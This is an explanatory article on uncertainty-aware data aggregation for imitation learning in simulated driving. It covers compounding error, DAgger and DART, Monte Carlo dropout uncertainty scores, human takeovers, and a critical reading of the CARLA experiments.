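# Scott Niekum and colleagues on uncertainty-aware data aggregation for safer imitation learning

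## Why small errors grow when a machine copies an expert

Uncertainty-aware imitation learning (UAIL) trains a neural network to drive from human demonstrations. Yuchen Cui, David Isele, Scott Niekum and Kikuo Fujimura published the method in 2019 in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*. Cui, who was at the University of Texas at Austin with Niekum, did the research during an internship at Honda Research Institute, where Isele and Fujimura worked. The network estimates how uncertain it is about its steering and throttle, and a human takes over when that uncertainty is high. The human's actions then become new training data. The aim is to record how a good driver gets out of trouble without first letting the car get into serious danger.

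Imitation learning trains a system to act by showing it what an expert does. Its simplest form is behavior cloning. For example, engineers record a human driver, store each camera image with the steering angle the driver chose at that moment, and train a network to predict the angle from the image. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Any standard supervised learning method can be used for the training, and the expert provides nothing further after the recording.

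Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right while driving on a straight road. The car is now a little off centre, and the next image shows the lane markings at an angle that hardly occurs in the recordings, because the human kept to the middle. The network's next prediction is therefore worse, the car drifts further, and the images become even less like the recordings. A human would steer back, but a careful driver seldom needs to, so the recordings contain few examples of this correction. The gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches on its own is called distribution shift, and the growth of small mistakes along the way is called compounding error. The problem appeared in one of the first neural-network cars, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that the car would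 steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover.

### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a ceiling on the damage. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the trained policy disagree with the expert on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If J stands for the expected total cost of a run, then

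J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

If errors merely added up, the extra cost would be Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1, but the bound is 10, a tenth of the run.

Because ε is an average over the run, a policy can reach the full 10 by making all its mistakes at the first step, with probability 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If one wrong move ruins everything after it, the policy loses all 100 steps one time in ten. If the same mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the expected loss is still about 5, because each mistake ruins half the run on average. These figures assume that the car never recovers from a mistake. On a real road, a competent driver can undo most small steering errors within a second or two, and the next method depends on that ability.

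### Two ways to record recoveries

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which appeared at a conference in 2011. It collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself gets into:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recording.
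2. Expert and learner then share control. The expert acts a fraction β of the time and the learner acts the rest.
3. For every state along the way, the algorithm stores the action the expert would take there, whoever had control.
4. The new examples join all the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole pool.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 while shrinking β, for instance by half each round, and keeps the policy that does best on validation data. In the simplest version, the expert controls the machine only in the first round and after that only supplies labels. Ross and colleagues found that this version often worked best.

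Their guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a term that does not grow with T. Here u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On an ordinary road, the expert is back on course in a few steps, so u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for behavior cloning. The guarantee also redefines ε as the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states that the successive learners visited. If no available policy fits those states well, the guarantee is weak.

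The guarantees of this family of algorithms also require that the loss be bounded and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), that the expert's average share of control shrink to zero, and that the number of rounds grow roughly with u times T, or with the square of that product when each round yields only a few runs. Cui and colleagues write that UAIL shares these guarantees. That claim seems generous, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights and nothing in UAIL forces the human's share of control towards zero.

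With DAgger, a human driver has to keep steering as if the wheel were connected even while the network controls the car. Cui and colleagues point out that random switches of control make it hard to drive naturally, because the driver so seldom feels the effect of their actions. Laskey and colleagues also criticize DAgger as tedious, computationally demanding because the policy is retrained after every round, and dangerous because a physical robot has to visit the bad states that early policies lead to. In their tests with a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran while gathering data earned over 80 percent less reward than the supervisor.

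The DART algorithm leaves the expert in control throughout and adds random noise to the expert's commands, a technique called noise injection. If the noise pushes a car to the left, for example, the driver corrects it, and the correction goes into the training set. Choosing the noise is difficult because it should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make, and nobody knows those before training. DART therefore alternates between collecting demonstrations and training a policy. After each round of training, it measures how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's on demonstrations held out from training. The typical size and direction of those differences set the noise for the next batch, with a scaling factor to account for how large the designer expects the final policy's errors to be.

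The argument for noise relies on an upper bound on the gap between a policy's error on the demonstrations and its error when it acts alone. The gap is at most T times the square root of half the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of trajectories differ. A deterministic expert without noise never produces the learner's mistaken trajectories, which makes the divergence infinite. Gaussian noise makes it finite. A finite divergence proves little by itself, since the gap cannot exceed T in any case, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

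In simulation, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks, and on the humanoid it reduced the supervisor's reward during collection by only 5 percent. Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave ten undisturbed demonstrations and then thirty more per condition. Behavior cloning succeeded 49 percent of the time and DART 79 percent. Doubling the noise setting lowered success to 72 percent, perhaps because the disturbance was too much for the people. With DART, a driver at least has one continuous job, but the car keeps pulling to one side, and the theory assumes that the pulling does not change how the person drives.

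DAgger switches control at random and DART adds noise at random, regardless of whether the network needs more data on the scene in front of the car. Cui and colleagues designed UAIL to take that need into account, and in their simulated driving tests it produced a more successful driver than simplified versions of DAgger and DART.

### Steering is harder to copy than a choice of moves

Since 2019 the theory has moved in two directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behavior cloning can perform much better than its reputation suggests. They train with the log loss, which penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, and they assume the expert is among the policies the learner could represent. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with the length of the task if the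 expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every time step. If the total reward for a run also stays fixed as the task gets longer, the number needed does not grow. Interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

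That would leave little for DAgger or UAIL to improve. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that these results, like Ross and Bagnell's, rely on the learner being able to match the expert's action exactly. A learner can do that when it picks from a finite list of moves, as in chess, but not when it sets a steering angle. If the driver chose 3.20 degrees and the network outputs 3.19, an all-or-nothing measure counts that as an error, so the network is wrong at practically every step, however close it comes.

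Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem concerns "simple" policies, which react only to the current state, vary smoothly with it, and add at most some random noise that is the same everywhere. They construct systems in which every such policy, in the worst case, makes action errors larger than the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor of order 1.05 to the power H, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps that factor is about 131, and over 200 steps it exceeds 17,000. The growth is capped at a level that depends on how smooth the policy is. This result is surprising because the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it.

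The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The demonstrations move only along one direction, so they contain no information about how the expert corrects a sideways error. Call the learner's sideways correction a. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies a sideways error by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. An expert who knows the system picks a = −1.4 or a = 0.9 and cancels the error at once. The learner has to pick one value for both. For errors to shrink, the factor must lie between −1 and 1, and the two factors are always 2.3 apart, so at least one lies outside. The best compromise is a = −0.25, and then errors grow by 15 percent a step in either system. (Left alone, the first system is stable only because motion in the demonstrated direction damps the sideways error. Copying the expert in that direction removes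 the damping.)

This construction fails if any one of the restrictions on the policy is dropped, so that the policy can be non-smooth, use its history, commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or have randomness that varies with the state. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, have this last property. In simulations of the hard system, a diffusion policy beat ordinary behavior cloning, and chunking helped further. Purely random control inputs did better than any of the learned policies.

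Plain behavior cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the expert's own trajectories spread widely enough around the usual path, which gives some support to the idea behind DART. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid it too. But when the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no policy of any kind can avoid it by learning from expert recordings alone.

It is less clear how much this matters for cars. The theorem shows that bad systems exist, but nobody has shown that a car on a road is one of them. The network that Cui and colleagues used does come close to the simple class, since it maps the current camera image and speed to steering and throttle. The theorem covers only learners that never go back to the expert, so methods that do may still avoid the problem.

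Recent experiments suggest that compounding error depends a good deal on what the learner can see. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers to copy an expert with access to the full state of the simulation, while the learner saw only the last few observations. As the task was lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, behavior cloning's shortfall grew strongly, and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth when the learner could represent the expert, so Song and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between expert and learner matters more than a shortage of data. Human driving seems to involve this kind of mismatch, since a person uses mirrors and memory, while the 2019 network had one front camera and a speed reading.

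Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, directly tested the effect of the amount of data, using a simulated robot that attaches a table leg. They varied how many actions the robot carried out before looking again, reasoning that a policy suffering from compounding error should do better when it makes fewer separate decisions. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert without long-term memory, the best policy carried out four actions at a time, which fits that reasoning. With 200 or more demonstrations, the effect was small. The expert's reliance on memory mattered more. A robot that sees only two frames cannot tell how long the expert had been pausing, so it may line up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. Zeng and colleagues then ran three rounds of corrections, in which a person marked the moment to step in on each failed run and the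 scripted expert took over from there. The problem remained because the expert's corrections also depended on memory. Human experts rely on memory too, so any method that collects their takeovers, including UAIL, may have the same problem.

### Niekum and safety by design

Niekum is a professor at UMass Amherst, where he directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab. In a description of his research questions for the university, he writes that learning systems in many real-world settings must provide "strong probabilistic guarantees of safe and correct performance", especially when they work near people. UAIL offers a weaker safeguard, a threshold on an uncertainty score with no stated probability that the car will stay safe.

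The driving paper fits better with another of Niekum's views. In a statement on the *Scott Niekum* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, he says that many safety problems, such as risk-aware learning, are "best addressed when AI systems are being designed". He argues that by the time many harms appear, it will be too late to change the underlying technology. In a 2019 workshop talk, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, he described his group's other work on safe imitation, in which they try to infer the reward that the expert is pursuing. The driving paper covers only the network's uncertainty about its next action.

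## How the network estimates its own uncertainty

A driving network outputs a steering angle for any image, however unfamiliar the scene, so UAIL needs a separate measure of how much to trust that angle. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model produced the data, and enough data would remove it. UAIL tries to detect epistemic uncertainty because another demonstration should help where it is high.

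If half the recorded drivers at a fork in the road went left and half went right, a thousand more recordings would not let a network predict the next driver's choice from the image. Pomerleau's early network often swung between the two directions at forks. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, dealt with this by giving their network a command along with the image: follow the road, turn left, turn right or go straight. Each command selects a separate set of final layers, called a branch. Cui and colleagues used this network in their experiments. If the network meets a type of junction that is missing from its recordings, its uncertainty is epistemic, because a few demonstrations could teach it what to do.

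Researchers do not fully agree on how to define epistemic uncertainty. UAIL measures disagreement between plausible models, while another definition depends on how many plausible models remain. Suppose the data have ruled out every model except two, one that steers hard left and one that steers hard right. As *Position* (2025) explains, epistemic uncertainty is then very high by the first definition but close to zero by the second.

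Whether there is "enough data" also depends on where the data come from, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, but a single example from the second does. Similarly, more hours of driving on dry roads may teach a network nothing about ice. This supports collecting data where the learner gets into difficulty, as both DAgger and UAIL do.

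### Dropout as a sample of plausible networks

Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which reduces the network's reliance on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and use the spread of the outputs to estimate the network's uncertainty.

The argument for this reading comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian method would keep a probability distribution over all possible sets, the posterior, which favours those that explain the data well. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a deep network, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a simpler distribution, in which each weight matrix has the form

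W = M × diag(z).

Training adjusts the matrix M, while z is a random list of zeros and ones, one per unit. A zero removes its unit, as dropout does. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimizes the KL divergence between this simple distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Under this interpretation, each run with dropout on samples one plausible network. The sampled networks should give similar outputs where the training data determine the answer and different outputs elsewhere.

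Codevilla and colleagues had already built dropout into their network, at 50 percent after the fully connected hidden layers and 20 percent after the convolutional ones, so Cui and colleagues could use it without retraining. With 20 passes per image, however, the network and the simulator together ran at only about three frames a second on one computer.

### From twenty outputs to one score

The 20 passes give 20 steering values and 20 throttle values, and Cui and colleagues sort each set into bins. The bins must be wide enough for the number of samples, since 20 values spread over hundreds of bins would rarely share one. Let p(c) be the fraction of samples in bin c, and let c* be the fullest bin, or mode, whose value can serve as the actual command. The score uses four measures:

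- **Entropy**, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), is zero when all the samples share a bin and grows as they spread out.
- **Variation ratio**, VR = 1 − p(c*), is the share of samples outside the fullest bin.
- **Spread around the mode**, SD, is the samples' average distance from c*. The paper calls it a standard deviation, but the formula does not square the distances.
- **Temporal divergence**, TD = Σ p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)], is the KL divergence from the previous frame's fractions q to the current ones.

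For each control, the score is then

U = (TD × H × VR + λ × SD)².

H and VR treat the bins as unordered categories, so they come out the same whether the samples differ by one degree or by ninety. SD accounts for the size of the disagreement. TD captures jumps in the outputs between neighbouring frames, which are a warning sign because driving is continuous. Cui and colleagues found TD, H and VR noisy on their own, so they multiplied them. The weight λ brings SD to a similar order of magnitude, and the square is meant to reduce noise further and to balance correct warnings against false alarms. They chose this form by experiment rather than deriving it from the Bayesian argument, and note that another network or task may need a different one.

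The product usefully keeps a sudden but unanimous change, such as the start of a planned turn, from adding to the score. Squaring doesn't change how a single score ranks frames, because everything inside the brackets is zero or positive. But when scores are added together, it makes a brief spike count for more than a long run of mild disagreement. UAIL adds scores over several frames in its takeover rule and across the two controls, where the total is the steering score plus 0.6 times the throttle score. Cui and colleagues also set the 0.6 by experiment.

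### A worked example

Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Suppose that in one frame 18 of the 20 samples fall in the bin at 0, one at 0.1 and one at 0.2, and that in the next frame the counts are 10, 6 and 4. For the second frame,

TD = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.52.

The paper gives no value for λ. With λ = 4, and a third frame that repeats the second, the steering score develops as follows:

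| Frame | Samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 | H | VR | TD | SD | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 1, 1 | 0.39 | 0.10 | needs an earlier frame | 0.015 | needs an earlier frame |
| 2 | 10, 6, 4 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 10, 6, 4 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The score falls by almost three quarters between the second and third frames, although the samples disagree by the same amount. With these settings, the score responds mostly to the start of a disagreement, so a car that stays in a confusing scene is soon rated safer than when it arrived. A larger λ would weaken this effect.

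If all 20 samples agree on a wrong action, H, VR and SD are all zero, so U is zero too, and the car could steer towards the kerb without any warning.

The formula also fails when a bin that now holds samples was empty in the previous frame, because TD then divides by zero. Cui and colleagues do not discuss this case. It should be common with only 20 samples, and it arises when samples that agreed closely first begin to spread out. The usual remedy is to add a small count to every bin, but the result depends heavily on the size of that count. Suppose all 20 samples in the first frame had been at 0. Adding 1 to every bin when computing TD gives a TD of 0.63 and a U of 0.37 in the second frame, while adding 0.01 gives a TD of 2.77 and a U of 2.9. Anyone reproducing UAIL has to guess this count as well as λ.

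### Predicting infractions

Cui and colleagues first tested whether the score rises before an infraction, meaning a collision, a crossing into the opposite lane or a drive onto the kerb. They used the network from Codevilla and colleagues, which was trained on two hours of human driving in Town 1 of the CARLA driving simulator, including about 12 minutes with injected noise. In the original tests, the network reached its destination in 88 percent of runs in Town 1 and 64 percent in the unfamiliar Town 2. Cui and colleagues tested it in Town 2, in familiar and unfamiliar weather, and kept only the test cases with at least one infraction.

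A warning counted as correct if an infraction followed within a set window of 3, 5 or 10 time steps, where three steps are about one second. Niekum and colleagues then drew ROC curves, which plot the share of correct warnings against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The full score had a larger area under the curve than the raw spread of either steering or throttle, though the paper does not give the areas as numbers. They did not test a weighted sum of the two raw spreads, so part of the advantage may come simply from watching both controls. They also chose routes on which the network did badly, so the test cannot show how often the score would raise false alarms on routes that the network drives well.

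The curves also differed in shape between commands, so Cui and colleagues conclude that each command needs its own threshold to reach a similar rate of correct warnings. This is plausible, since each command has its own branch of the network.

### Does the score notice unfamiliar places?

If the score measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be higher in unfamiliar towns and weather. Cui and colleagues collected five sets of 9,600 frames each and took the median score for each command. Averaged over commands, the median was 0.788 in the familiar town and 0.820 in the new one. It was 0.791 in familiar weather and 0.815 in unfamiliar weather. They describe this as a general trend, but the differences are only about 4 and 3 percent. The difference between two commands in the first set was much larger, with a median of 0.868 for right turns and 0.694 for following the road, even though the town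 and weather did not change.

Part of the gap between the towns comes from traffic. One of the three Town 1 sets had no other cars or pedestrians, and its scores were mostly the lowest. Excluding that set, the averages are 0.800 for Town 1 and 0.820 for Town 2. Within Town 2, unfamiliar weather lowered the median for three of the four commands. Medians describe typical frames, but an alarm depends on the highest scores, so the score could still pick out a few dangerous moments in a new town.

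These small differences fit a general objection to Monte Carlo dropout, that it can be overconfident away from the training data. In a test on atmospheric carbon dioxide, Gal and Ghahramani found that the spread grew beyond the range of the data in networks with ReLU units, which the driving network also uses, but stayed bounded with TanH units. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, also used ReLU units, but got a different result when they fitted simple curves to data with a gap in the middle. The spread from dropout stayed nearly constant inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while two standard Bayesian methods became less certain there. Their networks were tiny, so the result may not carry over to a large driving network, but it shows that ReLU units don't guarantee a wider spread away from the training data.

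In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 dropout passes through a network that detects coughs in audio recordings. The entropy of its averaged prediction was lower on wrong answers (0.451) than on right ones (0.571), the reverse of what an uncertainty estimate should show. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy from 78.2 to 60.4 percent. For many of the errors, the passes disagreed little, much like the zero-score case in the formula above.

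The closest evidence on driving comes from *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The study compared dropout with ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much several separately trained networks disagree about the same image. The networks had learned to steer by behavior cloning, and the test covered 265 failures in bad weather, in darkness or with deliberately faulty networks. The best dropout setting caught 92 percent of the failures, but only 37 percent of its alarms were correct. An ensemble of 50 networks caught 94 percent, with 96 percent of alarms correct. An ensemble of five also caught 94 percent, with 78 percent of alarms correct, and needed less time per image than dropout. When predicting failures three seconds ahead in moderately bad weather, however, the 50-network ensemble caught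 only 70 percent and dropout 63 percent.

Another problem with dropout is that its uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the dropout rate. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this dependence as the main reason the estimates are less well calibrated than those of ensembles. In Grewal and colleagues' tests, a rate of 5 percent worked best, far below the rates in the network that Cui and colleagues used.

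Cui and colleagues' method can also work without dropout, since their score accepts the outputs of an ensemble and their algorithm can use any other uncertainty estimate. Grewal and colleagues' results suggest that replacing dropout with an ensemble would be worthwhile. Similarly, in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025), sample efficiency fell by 28 percent when dropout replaced an ensemble.

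Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, found less benefit from better estimators. They used uncertainty to decide whether a robot should act on its reading of a human activity or fall back on a safe default. Once the network was reasonably accurate, dropout, a three-network ensemble and simple confidence scores led to nearly the same decisions, and the choice of threshold mattered far more. Unfamiliar conditions, where ensembles seem to have their main advantage, may explain the difference from the driving results. Below a certain accuracy, which varied with the dataset, no estimator reliably ranked the errors. That is a concern for UAIL, which starts relying on its score in the first round, when its network is least accurate.

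Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same, if training leads every member to the same prediction. Another option is to measure how far an input lies from known examples in the network's internal representation. Solkhan and colleagues found that this worked much better than dropout, but a threshold they tuned on one part of their data failed on another. The F1 score, which combines missed coughs and false alarms, fell from 82 to 34 percent.

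## How the learner hands control to the human, and what the driving tests found

UAIL adds up the uncertainty score over the last few frames and lets the human drive whenever the total is above a threshold. Cui and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Train the network on all the demonstrations so far.
2. Place the car at a random starting point and clear the memory that holds the last W scores.
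3. At each frame, compute the score and write it over the oldest one in the memory.
4. Store the current observation together with the action the expert takes there.
5. If the scores in the memory add up to more than the threshold η, the expert's action moves the car. Otherwise the network's action does.
6. Once the dataset reaches size B, go back to step 1 and retrain.

As written, this loop collects data only once, because later rounds start with a dataset already at size B. Presumably B should grow with each round.

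The network regains control as soon as the total is no longer above η. Suppose the memory holds three scores, η is 0.3, and the car is on a familiar road where each frame scores 0.02. The dropout samples then spread out as in the worked example above. The first frame with this spread scores 0.30, and each further frame with the same spread scores 0.08. Starting from the first of these frames, the totals are 0.34, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.24. The human therefore drives for three frames and the network takes over again on the fourth, although its samples are spread exactly as widely as when the human took over.

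Cui and colleagues do not report the values of W and η they used. Their infraction tests suggested that each driving command needs its own threshold, but the algorithm has only one. It also uses the same threshold to hand control to the human and to return it to the learner, so control can switch repeatedly while the total stays close to η. A minimum length for each takeover would prevent this.

### Uncertainty decides who drives

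In step 4, UAIL adds the expert's action to the dataset at every frame, whoever is driving. In the pseudocode, a frame with a score of zero adds as much data as a frame that triggers a takeover. The paper's abstract blurs this point by describing the method as using uncertain states "to selectively acquire new training data". UAIL selects data indirectly, by changing who drives, which changes where the car goes and therefore which frames are recorded.

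UAIL therefore labels data just as DAgger does, but uses an uncertainty threshold, rather than chance, to decide whether the human or the network drives. As with DAgger, the human has to keep steering while the network has control, so the actions recorded during those turns are only guesses about what the human would do if the wheel worked. UAIL should make this less awkward, because the human has real control in the uncertain scenes, where good corrections matter most.

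### Does DAgger's guarantee carry over?

Cui and colleagues claim that UAIL shares DAgger's no-regret guarantee but do not prove it. A method has no regret if, over many rounds, the average loss of its successive policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each round's loss is measured on the states the car visited in that round.

Part of DAgger's argument carries over to UAIL. Both methods label every visited state and retrain on all the collected data, so under the same assumptions about the loss, UAIL's policies should come to imitate the expert well on the states visited while the human and network share control. But the finished network drives alone, so the proof must also establish that it will meet similar states. Ross and colleagues do this by shrinking the expert's share of control. If the expert acts with probability β at each of T steps, the learner drives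 the whole run with probability (1 − β)^T, which is at least 1 − Tβ. With 300 steps and β = 0.001, that probability is at least 70 percent. Once β falls well below 1/T, the expert's help hardly changes which states the car visits.

UAIL has no β that a designer can shrink, but a similar argument works with p, the probability that a run contains at least one takeover. Because the learner drives the remaining runs by itself, its average loss per step when driving alone can exceed its loss during collection by at most p times the largest possible loss. UAIL keeps the guarantee if p approaches zero over the rounds, which happens only if the uncertainty total stops crossing the threshold.

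There are reasons to doubt that it would. The median score was barely lower in the town where the network had trained than in a new one, so training in a town did little to reduce the score there. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also argues, based on tests in another driving simulator, that uncertainty estimates with a preset threshold adapt poorly as the learner changes.

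Suppose the network becomes uncertain at the start of every sharp left turn, and the human takes over each time. The recordings contain the human's path around the corner, but not the states the network would have reached on its own. After training, the network must drive the whole turn itself, and a small error halfway round can take it into states that no run has visited. This is distribution shift again, in the places where the network was weakest. Further rounds could fix this if the retrained network became confident enough to drive a little further into the turn each time.

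When the score misses a mistake, the network keeps control and the car drifts into trouble. The human's corrections then go into the dataset, as they would with DAgger. These corrections are useful training data, but collecting them involves the danger that UAIL is supposed to avoid.

Early takeovers can also waste human effort on things the learner already does well. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied when the expert took over as a simulated robot arm opened a drawer, while keeping the number of expert actions in training the same. After retraining, the robot succeeded 42 percent of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78 percent if the expert had waited until step 80.

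Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about the theory. They write in *RLIF* that letting an expert decide when to step in changes the distribution of states but not DAgger's regret bound. But their own bound uses the learner's error on the states the learned policy visits. It shows that a policy with low error there performs well, but not that training on takeover data produces such a policy.

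Even a complete proof would have little bearing on the driving tests. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. The no-regret property concerns performance over many rounds, but Cui and colleagues ran one round of collection. Ross and colleagues ran DAgger for 20 rounds in their own tests, and their simulated go-kart did not stop falling off its track entirely until after 15 rounds.

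### Twelve drivers, three ways of collecting data

The main experiment tested whether UAIL collects more useful data than competing methods for the same driving time and human effort. Cui and colleagues took the human driving data that Codevilla and colleagues had provided, removed every file that contained an infraction, and used part of the remainder as the starter set. Twelve people, eleven with a US driving licence and one with a learner's permit, then used a steering wheel to drive a simulated car in Town 1. They produced two hours of driving under each of three conditions, or about ten minutes per person in each condition if they shared the time equally.

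Random mixing gave the network control 40 percent of the time, at random moments. Noise injection disturbed the steering every five frames, by up to 30 degrees from the car's current heading. UAIL switched control to the human when uncertainty was high.

Random mixing is DAgger limited to one round, and noise injection is DART limited to one round, with a fixed noise setting instead of one fitted to the network's errors. These limits remove much of what makes both methods work. UAIL also had only one round, but its takeovers still responded to the network's uncertainty.

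Cui and colleagues added each batch of new driving to the starter set and trained a network on each combined set. For the baseline, they added randomly chosen files from the old pool instead. All four datasets were the same size. The networks then drove routes through junctions in both towns, with a balanced mix of left turns, right turns and straight crossings. None of the training data came from Town 2.

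| Added to the starter set | Infraction rate during collection | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Random old files (baseline) | – | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| All old files | – | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Most uncertain old files | – | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
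| New driving, random mixing | 20.05% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| New driving, noise injection | 19.54% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| New driving, UAIL | 13.83% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

UAIL had the highest success rate in both towns and the lowest infraction rate during data collection. It beat the baseline by 22 points in Town 1, the familiar town, and 27 in Town 2, the new one, but some of that gain may come from having twelve new drivers in the data. The comparisons with random mixing and noise injection are fairer because the new driving for all three methods came from the same group of people in the same town. UAIL beat random mixing by 16 points in Town 1 and 17 in Town 2, and it beat noise injection by one point in Town 1 and ten in Town 2.

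### Could the lead be luck?

Cui and colleagues report a single figure for each dataset, with no error bars or repeated training runs. Repeated runs matter for networks of this kind. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained one driving network 12 times for the same simulator, changing only the random seed, and report that the success rate could change by up to 42 percent in dense traffic. When the network had already been trained to recognize images, the figure was 4 percent in empty towns but still 38 percent in dense traffic. Their network and routes were different, so these numbers do not transfer directly. But with variation this large, a one-point lead is not evidence of a better method, and even a ten-point lead could be luck.

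The number of test routes also matters, but Cui and colleagues do not report it. If each network drove its own random sample of routes, a gap between 0.61 and 0.51 would need about 190 routes per network to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, even if training runs never varied. Using the same routes for every network would probably lower that number. The lead over random mixing is larger and therefore somewhat more convincing.

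The sizes of the datasets are also unclear. The original network learned from two hours of driving. The baseline dataset was only part of the pool, yet it was as large as the starter set and the added new driving combined. Since there were two hours of new driving, either the pool held more than the original two hours, or Cui and colleagues trained on only some of the new recordings.

### Choosing from old recordings

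In a separate test, Cui and colleagues used the score without any takeovers. They ranked the files in the old pool by accumulated uncertainty and added the top ones to the starter set, up to the size of the baseline. The resulting network succeeded on 68 percent of routes in Town 1 and 51 percent in Town 2, which was 16 and 17 percentage points more than with randomly chosen files. It also beat the network trained on the entire pool, which succeeded on 55 and 40 percent.

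Cui and colleagues suggest that the pool mixes several driving styles, and that less data can then train a better driver. Codevilla and colleagues found something similar in 2019. They compared training on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and got their best results in most scenarios with 10. They attribute this to a lack of diversity, since collecting more data adds ordinary driving much faster than rare situations.

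Another possible explanation is that the filter picked out files in which the car recovers after being pushed off course. A car that has just been pushed off course sees unfamiliar images, so these files may have scored high. When Codevilla and colleagues trained without the few minutes of driving that contained injected noise, success fell by 32 points in Town 1 and 42 in Town 2. Cui and colleagues do not say which files the filter chose.

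Cui and colleagues acknowledge that methods like UAIL need new expert demonstrations, which may be unavailable or unwelcome. They suggest that later work could use the uncertainty as a signal for reinforcement learning instead. Their own filter needs no new driving, and it still beat random mixing in both towns and matched noise injection in Town 2. UAIL reached its destination more often than the filtered network, by 6 and 10 points, but the filtered network drove slightly further between infractions in both towns. The evidence that the uncertainty score can find useful data is therefore at least as good as the evidence that takeovers help. Cui and colleagues did not try filtering the new UAIL recordings by the same score, which would be an obvious next step.

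### Were the three methods equally hard work?

Cui and colleagues chose the settings for random mixing and noise injection by trial, aiming for the network to take control, or noise to be injected, as often as possible while an experienced driver could still handle the car. They then asked the drivers to rank the three conditions by ease, without telling them which was which. T-tests showed no significant differences (p = 0.481, 0.741 and 0.770), and they concluded that the conditions took similar effort.

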